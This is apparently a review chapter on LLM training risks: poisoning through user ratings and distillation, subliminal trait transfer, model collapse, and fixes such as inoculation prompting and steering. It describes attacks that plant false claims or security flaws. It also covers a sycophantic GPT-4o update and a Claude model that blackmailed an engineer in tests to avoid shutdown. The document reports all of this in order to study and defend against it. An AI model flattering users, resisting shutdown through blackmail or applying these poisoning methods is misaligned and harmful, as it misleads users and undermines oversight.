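Another option is to reward raters for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies how to adjust raters' weights over time so that truthful raters gain more long-term influence or pay than those who misreport. This works only on people who care about those rewards. Someone with a political or commercial reason to change the system may be willing to give up both.

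Malicious users can do harm even without special access. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could plant false claims using only prompts and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. On multiple-choice questions about invented creatures, the model chose the false answer 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the attack, up from 5%. When they planted false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%.

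It was much harder to change what the model wrote in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false claims in only 16% of open-ended answers. The exception was code, where 200 malicious ratings led the model to include a known security flaw in 60% of its solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. With DPO, the false claims appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers.

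Success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings and not on their percentage, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. Theoretical work seems to point the other way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They studied attackers who reverse existing ratings, and showed that for a simplified form of DPO the attacker must reverse at least

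G / 2β

of them. Here β is a training setting, and G measures how strongly the honest ratings pull the system away from the attacker's goal.

This formula suggests how to reconcile the findings. If many honest ratings bear on the behaviour the attacker wants to change, G grows with the dataset, and so does the number of false ratings required. But G stays small however large the dataset becomes if hardly any honest ratings concern the attacker's subject, as in Hillel and colleagues' data, where nobody else was rating claims about their invented creatures.

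Reliability scores offer little protection against an attack on one narrow subject. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time on most topics but reverses his votes on one that makes up 2% of his ratings. His overall accuracy is still 88%, and his weight falls only from 2.20 to 2.03, although the correct weight on the topic he is attacking would be −2.20. Developers would have to estimate reliability separately for each topic, which takes many more ratings, or limit how much any one account can contribute to a topic. Two hundred votes on the same obscure claim would be harder to spot if the attacker spread them across two hundred accounts instead of using one.

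Developers don't need raters for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training a model on such checks leaves attackers no ratings to poison. But programs can't check in the same way whether an answer is kind or whether advice to a worried person is wise.

### When honest ratings reward flattery

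Raters can also mislead a system without making a mistake or telling a lie. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said users' ratings had probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

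Adding a useful signal can suddenly reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1.39 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.37. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.31. Estimating each user's reliability would not fix this, since most users may be honestly reporting what they like.

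OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of its offline tests specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said after talking to the model that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

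OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when the measured results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

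## Training on the output of other AI models

Collecting demonstrations and ratings from people takes time, and a model that already has a skill can produce examples of it much faster. In distillation, a student model learns from the output of such a model, called the teacher, which may be larger, more specialised or an earlier version of the same system.

### What distillation saves and what comes with it

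The computation a language model needs for each word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a student with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth as much as a teacher with 70 billion.

Distillation also saves people the work of writing examples. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. They discarded the solutions with wrong answers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Its accuracy on a test of such problems rose from 30.0% to 61.2%. The researchers needed to know the final answers, but nobody had to write a solution. Because the teacher and student were the same size, the gain probably came from copying only solutions with correct answers.

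A student can learn from the teacher's text or, if the developer has access to them, from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. In both cases the penalty works as it does in pretraining, so the student does best by matching the teacher's probabilities. The penalty doesn't distinguish the skill the developer wants from the teacher's other habits, so a perfect student would reproduce the teacher's mistakes, opinions and quirks of style along with its maths. Developers usually try to prevent this by removing any output that shows an unwanted trait, but the student can pick up the trait anyway.

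### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They made a teacher from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, by adding a system prompt, which is an instruction given to a model before every conversation. In the prompt, they told the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies.

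A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Depending on the teacher, this removed between 23% and 38% of the replies, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists for ten passes, without the system prompt.

The researchers then asked for the student's favourite animal in 50 different ways. The original model had answered "owl" 12% of the time, and the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time. They tried five animals and five trees, and every student moved towards its teacher's favourite. Students that trained on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt showed no comparable shift, and training on numbers from teachers with other favourites did not make students name the target more often.

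Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training makes a model give hostile or harmful answers on many other subjects. This teacher wrote lists of numbers too, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Its student gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of two harmless teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

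When the same teacher wrote solutions to maths problems instead, the filter removed 56% of them, including every wrong answer and anything another model judged suspicious. About 8% of the student's answers were still harmful, and some recommended murder.

Several tests suggest that the meaning of the text did not carry the trait, although the filter could have missed subtle clues. When Cloud and colleagues asked a model to identify the hidden trait from the data, it did no better than chance. Training on the dataset changed GPT-4.1 nano's favourite animal, but putting the entire dataset in its prompt did not reliably do so. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect.

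### Why a shared starting model matters

The meaning of the data does not seem to carry the trait, since any capable model should then pick it up. When Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers from four OpenAI models, preferences passed reliably only to copies of the same model and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Those two reportedly started from the same initial parameters, while the smaller versions of GPT-4.1 did not share them. Preferences also failed to pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

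They proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and a small training step changes the teacher's parameters by d. For any input, related to the trait or not, let g be the gradient of the output, which records how much the output changes as each parameter changes. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g·d. If the student trains to reduce the square of that difference, its parameters move in proportion to (g·d)g. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is then proportional to

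(g·d)g · d = (g·d)²,

and a square can't be negative. The student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never the opposite way.

For example, suppose that a model's next number depends on 3a + b, where a and b are parameters, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. Training raises the teacher's a by 0.1, so its numbers rise by 0.3. The student, which learns only from the numbers, makes up the difference by raising a and b in the ratio 3 to 1. Its b rises although the teacher's b did not change, but its a rises too, so its preference for owls increases.

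If the two models start with different parameters, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to owls, and the student mostly learns those differences.

The theorem covers a single small step in which the student learns from the teacher's full output. The experiments used many steps, sampled text and a filter. In the main experiment, a prompt created the teacher's preference without changing its parameters. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with fine-tuned teachers, which are closer to the theorem's assumptions. The proof does not establish how strong the trait will be after realistic training.

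A small network that recognises handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Cloud and colleagues gave this teacher network extra outputs with no meaning, then trained a student to copy only those outputs in response to random noise. The student learned to recognise digits with high accuracy without seeing any, as long as it had started as a copy of the untrained teacher. A student that started out different recovered some of the effect if it first learned to imitate the untrained teacher. Developers often begin by training a model to imitate another, so two models with separate origins may become similar enough for traits to pass between them.

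### What the student learns from the numbers

Researchers first looked for the signal in particular tokens. One proposal was that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Later researchers found that students acquired the preference even without those numbers, and traced most of the signal to a few positions in the text where teachers with different favourites would write different next tokens.

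In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an account of what the student does with that signal. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a particular direction. The researchers measured how the prompt about loving an animal shifted the teacher's activity on average, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

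Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost completely prevented the student from acquiring the trait. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The theory also helps predict which preferences students will acquire. For four of the 16 animals tested, the vector could not make the original Qwen model name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why students from other model families usually don't acquire the trait.

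Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found conflicting evidence. In their experiments, a student imitated a steering vector when they had biased its teacher with one, but not when they had used a prompt. They calculated their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the biasing prompt itself, so a student could imitate the prompt's effect without resembling Hadley and Gultepe's vector. This difference doesn't resolve the conflict, because Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers.

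They also added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student. This made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma, a Google model, and 1.3 times as large in Llama, a Meta model. The noise should have weakened the effect if the teacher's numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. The result supports the idea that the signal depends on accidental connections that teacher and student share.

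Any single list contributes very little to the student's trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each list by how much the biased prompt raised its probability. After one training step, the correlation between this score and the student's movement towards the trait was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging within groups makes correlations look stronger, but the result is consistent with a weak signal that accumulates.

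Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each of the model's weight matrices. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

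*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate at every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. When each rank had its best learning rate, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats, so LoRA reduces the data needed for transfer but isn't essential to it.

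Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting how a student can change favours simple solutions. A single shift towards cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising thousands of lists. They chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how large the effect can get, not how large it usually is.

### Where the effect appears and where it does not

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on three models that anyone can download. The effect was clear in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than those for animals. A Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for one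 that had trained on ordinary numbers. But when the teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers, their students named those animals less often than the control student did.

Ministral may not be immune, because the result depends on how researchers train the student. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe, who searched for suitable settings for each model, found that Llama students named their teacher's favourite nearly every time.

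There is also growing evidence that traits sometimes pass between models with different starting points. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between model families through numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for trees and colours passed between small models of different sizes and families when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities.

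Preferences pass between model families more easily through text on ordinary subjects. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that students from several other families acquired a teacher's liking for a person, country or religion from its answers to broad, open-ended requests. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and that people and AI judges could often identify these traces by reading the answers. The preference may therefore have spread through ordinary meaning that the filter missed. Using a teacher from another family reduces a developer's risk from hidden patterns but not from subtle slant.

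### What filters miss and what might catch it

A filter that reads examples one at a time can't catch a signal that is spread over the whole dataset. Suppose a biased teacher model writes the digit 7 in 10.5% of places instead of 10%. A list of ten digits then contains 1.05 sevens on average instead of 1, a difference too small to detect in any one list. Across 10,000 lists there are about 500 extra sevens, more than five times the standard deviation expected by chance. Training accumulates evidence across examples in the same way, although the real patterns are more complex than a surplus of sevens.

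Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists. Given one of each, it would identify which list came from the model with the preference about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Comparing whole datasets could work better, but a developer needs a clean sample from the same model.

Yanagisawa and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method penalises the student for changing its output probabilities too much early on, then gradually relaxes the penalty. Across five models that learned from maths solutions, the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 under ordinary training. Maths accuracy rose by an average of 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training, though Llama's gain shrank by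 more than seven points. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some layers worked less consistently.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Feng and colleagues that limiting a student's changes strengthens transfer. Some of their penalties limited how far the parameters moved, which might encourage a small change that reproduces the teacher's numbers by adopting its preference. That doesn't explain why, when they trained students with DPO, a stronger penalty on output changes also increased transfer, since such a penalty directly discourages the student from changing its numbers. Developers therefore can't assume that a training method that limits changes protects the student, and should test the exact settings they plan to use.

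If the developer knows which trait to block, more targeted methods are available. Liu and colleagues cut malicious replies from 29.55% to 6.45% by limiting how far the student could move in that trait's direction. A trait is harder to block when nobody suspects it.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that would make the teacher model most likely to produce a given dataset. In theory, no prompt makes the data more likely than the one the teacher actually had. Their method, SALVE, correctly identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best existing method they tried. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher with a steering vector.

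SALVE also found traits in datasets whose students had shown no sign of them. When the researchers changed how they trained those students, the trait sometimes appeared. A student that doesn't show a trait therefore doesn't prove that its training data is free of that trait, and another developer who trains on the same data may get a different result.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) use one teacher to generate datasets for several unrelated tasks, train a copy of the same base model on each dataset, and look for parameter changes that the copies share. A hidden trait should affect every copy by a similar amount, whereas useful skills vary with the task.

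Suppose that three copies change by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average change is larger for the skill (6) than for the trait (1), but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The researchers then exaggerate the change in the trait's direction to see how it affects the model's behaviour, and remove the change if it is unwanted.

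The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others, or that the tasks require. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences, which are simpler than most traits that worry developers.

### When models learn from models, round after round

Subliminal learning can happen in a single round of distillation. Another problem, model collapse, develops when each model trains on the output of the one before. Common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear, so later models' output is less varied and less accurate.

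The simplest example is a model that only has to reproduce a bell curve. It receives 100 samples from the true curve, takes their average as its mean, and takes their average squared distance from that mean as its variance. The next model does the same with 100 samples from the first model's curve, and so on. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so each fit keeps only 99% of the previous variance on average. After 100 rounds, the expected share of the original variance is

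(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A few runs in which the variance grew pull this average up, and half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original variance. A standard correction that multiplies each estimate by 100/99 would keep the average at its original value, but a typical run would still end with about 36%. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples per round, about 99% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds.

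Rare items can vanish much sooner. If 1% of documents mention some fact, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model that learns only from that sample can't pass the fact on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a simple model of this process in which only one output eventually survives. Each output's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. The same is true of variants in a population whose members copy each other at random and never discover anything new.

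Less common answers disappear faster when developers have a model favour its most probable answers, which they often do, for example by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. If there are two possible answers and one has a 10% share, its share falls to 1.2% in the first round and about 0.015% in the second.

Xie and Hu report that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. They also cite studies in which keeping real data in every round's training set reduced the problem. The bell curve example suggests how these findings can both be true. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round come from the true curve, the average variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of shrinking towards zero. With 50 real samples, it settles at about 99%.

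Keeping old data also helps. If each round adds 100 synthetic samples to everything collected before, including the first 100 real ones, the average variance never falls below about 98% of its original value, even though real samples make up only 1% of the total after 100 rounds. Collapse is severe in the bell-curve example because each round discards the data used to train earlier models.

Judging by the evidence that Xie and Hu review, the dispute in 2026 is mainly about how much real data is enough and whether a small, lasting loss should count as collapse. They report that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. A language model can also lose far more than a bell curve can. It could keep 95% of the variety in its writing and still lose thousands of rare facts. Fresh human text can restore such facts, much as migrants brought the kayak back to the Polar Inuit.

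### A developer's choices

Developers need to vet a teacher model for more than the skill it will teach. Cloud and colleagues point out that models may be misaligned before alignment training is finished, so data they generate at that stage could pass their faults on to later versions. A teacher that cheats on its tasks could pass on that tendency even through solutions that look honest.

Starting the student from a different base model than the teacher's weakens the hidden channel. Model names don't reliably show whether the bases differ, since GPT-4.1 shares a starting point with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4.1 nano. Developers therefore need records of where their models came from, which companies don't always publish. If the only suitable student shares the teacher's base, developers can inspect the data with a method such as SALVE.

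Fresh human data and verified model output protect against different losses. Human text restores things that models have stopped producing. Checking answers adds information from outside the training loop, which is how a small model could double its maths score by learning from a copy of itself. But a check protects only what it measures. The student models that gave harmful answers after learning from maths had trained only on solutions with correct answers. Xie and Hu list fewer distinct phrases and worse performance on rare subjects among the early signs of collapse, so developers can watch for both during repeated training.

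Testing the student under a single prompt can miss an inherited trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. Tests should therefore include both the training prompts and the prompts customers will use.

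Direct questions can also miss a trait the student has acquired. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also tend to acquire traits similar to the teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers and then connected it to an image generator, which drew the teacher's favourite animal more often.

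Developers should also examine the student's internal workings, because a list of questions won't cover a trait that nobody has thought of. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that comparing a model's activity before and after narrow training can reveal what the training was about. Amjith and colleagues identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone, including traits that did not show up in the images. A student trained on more varied material may be harder to analyze this way.

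## Learning a skill from a source without its faults

The best teacher a developer can find may also be biased, flattering or careless. Suppose a model explains medical research clearly and accurately but flatters the reader in 95% of its answers. Discarding every flattering answer would leave only 5% of the data, and rejecting the teacher would lose the skill. Another model could rewrite the answers without the flattery, but that takes extra computation, and the rewriter may add new faults.

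Diluting bad examples with good ones can hide a fault without removing it, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful conversations and insecure code. Training on such code can cause wider harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when the researchers added a system prompt instruction to format answers as Python strings, which made the questions look more like the code examples. Some models still had the problem after further training on 10,000 good conversations.

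Inoculation prompting, preventative steering and gradient routing all keep the faulty examples but change what the model learns from them. Each method uses a temporary element to account for the fault during training, so that the rest of the model changes less, and the developer then removes that element.

### Asking for the fault during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains a model on examples preceded by an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then drops the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on answers to short maths problems, rewritten in capitalised Spanish. After ordinary training on these answers, the model used both Spanish and capitals, even in general conversation. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost always answered in English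 afterwards, often still in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

The method also worked when the two traits were in separate examples. A model trained on a half-Spanish, half-French dataset answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model never answered in Spanish.

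Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training has less to correct. The effect could be large. With the usual penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives an answer, training pushes up the answer's log-odds with a strength of 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still learns to use them at nearly full strength.

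Real training separates traits less cleanly. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers written in capitals, treating evil as the fault and capitals as the harmless trait to keep. Another model rated how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Evil score | Answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.9 | 99.4% |
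| Inoculation, with one of three prompts at random | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Inoculation removed about two thirds of the fault and nearly half of the harmless trait. Using the same prompt every time blocked almost all the evil but also blocked the capitals. The way Grant and colleagues trained the model may explain part of the reduction in the harmless trait. They applied the penalty to the prompt as well as the answer, which made inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly. In Tan and colleagues' tests on the same model, inoculating against Spanish did not impair the learning of capitals.

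The developer has to know roughly what the fault is. In Grant and colleagues' tests, prompts made of random sentences left 97% of the evil, and neutral instructions left 95%. But a general description can be enough. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned to write insecure code, which the prompt did not mention.

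Inoculation can even work against a backdoor that the developer suspects but hasn't found. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code that contained a trigger. They put the same prompt before every example, saying that the assistant was malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. This prevented most of the harm from the trigger, although the prompt didn't name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. Prompts that didn't mention any trigger were much less effective.

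### How an inoculated fault comes back

An inoculated model can still produce the unwanted behaviour in some contexts. When Tan and colleagues gave the system prompt "You write secure code" to models inoculated against the effects of insecure code, they got misaligned answers.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness with three datasets: insecure code, obvious lies, and answers in the persona of Hitler. The inoculated models behaved well on standard tests, but the misalignment returned with the inoculation prompt, with harmless prompts of a similar form, and with some prompts that had the opposite meaning. A customer who writes "You are an honest assistant" might therefore trigger the behaviour the developer was trying to prevent. Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, so the problem may also occur outside experiments.

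The misalignment was usually weaker, though still present, when a model trained on answers it wrote itself. This is little help to a developer who wants to copy another model's skill, because those answers come from the other model. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word, added as a new token, instead of an ordinary instruction to mark the model as being in quarantine. No customer would type that word by accident, but related English phrases, such as "quarantine mode", still increased misalignment. Negating the prompt often failed to prevent this, though the results varied widely between training runs.

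*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the fault when it puts the model in an internal state more like the one the inoculation prompt produces. Developers could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test before release.

Researchers are also trying to remove the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. Developers can do this only for prompts they think of, and customers will write others. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for inoculation and reports fewer surprising backdoors.

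### Steering towards the fault during training

Preventative steering works on a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. To make one for flattery, a developer has the model answer the same kinds of question in a flattering and a non-flattering way, and records its average internal activity in each case. The vector is the difference:

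v = average activity when flattering − average activity when not flattering.

During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector to the activity h at one layer of the network, so that the next layer receives

h + εv,

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer removes the vector.

The name "preventative steering" can be confusing, because the vector pushes the model towards the fault. Suppose the training examples have a flattery level of 6 and the vector adds 8. To fit the examples, training has to bring the model's own level to −2, where it stays after the developer removes the vector. Without the vector, training would have raised the model's own level to 6.

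Steering can reduce a fault the model already has. Grant and colleagues started with a model that was already evil and trained it further on evil answers. Steering left its evil score 61 points lower than training without protection did, while inoculation with three prompts lowered it by only 0.7. In a similar test, a single fixed prompt did somewhat better than three, but still much worse than steering. An inoculation prompt mostly removes the pressure to become more evil, whereas a strong enough steering vector reverses that pressure.

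The reversal explains only part of the protection. When Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that pointed along the vector, steering still protected the model, but less well.

Steering also requires the developer to know the fault. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can produce a persona vector from just a plain-language description of the trait, but someone has to supply that description. The wrong vector hardly helps. When Grant and colleagues used a vector for sycophancy instead of evil, their model still learned 95% of the evil it would have learned without protection, and with a random vector it learned 98%.

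In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended effects in three open models trained on sycophantic or made-up answers. Even at the highest steering strength they tried, which was 3, the models kept much of the fault. They scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for making things up, compared with 89% to 100% without steering. The vectors may have been too weak, since *Inoculation Adapters* found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1. But Grant and colleagues found that strengths of 3 or more also blocked the harmless trait.

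Steering against made-up answers had a much larger effect on whether the largest model gave harmful help. Attempts to get such help succeeded 91.2% of the time without steering and 6.3% with it. But steering the same model against sycophancy raised its compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one test, though another test showed a slight improvement. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

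### Confining the fault to a removable part

With gradient routing, the developer chooses which part of the network learns from each example. In ordinary training, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the penalty. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes multiplying those changes by a mask that depends on the example, usually 1 for the parts that may learn from it and 0 for the rest. The whole network still helps to produce the answer. If the developer lets only one part learn from the faulty examples, deleting that part should remove the fault.

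Suppose a model's tendency to flatter is a + b, where a comes from the part of the model the developer will keep and b from the part they will delete. Both start at 0, and training on flattering examples pushes their sum towards 10. Ordinary training raises each to 5, so deleting b leaves a tendency of 5. If the flattering examples can change only b, then b rises to 10, and deleting it leaves a tendency of 0.

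The method may also tolerate some missing labels. Suppose the developer fails to mark one flattering example in ten, and training on the unmarked ones changes both a and b. As b rises, it accounts for more of the flattery, leaving less for the model to learn from the unmarked examples. By the end, a has reached only about 0.9. If the developer had instead discarded the marked examples and trained on the rest for long enough, the missed tenth would have raised the total to 10. A real network won't separate the flattery this neatly, but Tan and colleagues note that gradient routing can cause a chosen region to absorb a trait.

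Routing requires the developer to know which examples contain the fault, while inoculation does not. Routing also works poorly when the same text carries both the skill and the fault. If every medical answer is both expert and flattering, sending whole answers to the removable part sends the medical knowledge there too. The masks can apply to individual tokens, so a developer could mark only the flattering phrases. But a careless answer may be wrong because it omits a warning, and then there are no tokens to mark.

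Routing is better suited to knowledge that comes in separate documents. In 2026, Anthropic described a related method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The method confines knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses to modules that developers can switch on or off.

### Copying reasons as well as acts

A learner who copies only what a source does can't tell which parts matter, like the children who copied useless steps when opening a puzzle box. If the source also explains its choices, the learner may be able to apply the explanation to situations the source never encountered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*.

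Researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

They then generated new answers to such scenarios with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant in the examples again always behaved well, but it explained its ethical reasoning more often. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much text reduced it to about 1%.

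After training on 3 million tokens of an assistant advising users about ethical dilemmas, the model did as well on the tests as it had after training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled them. In the advice data, the assistant was never in the dilemma itself and had no tools, whereas in the tests it acted on its own. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training on the scenarios had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in that audit, so it made the problem harder to detect without fixing much of it.

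The advice came from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that had misbehaved in the tests. It drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, the model trained on the advice misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Revising its answers against an explicit standard made a flawed model a good source, which is possible when a model can recognise good conduct more reliably than it behaves well.

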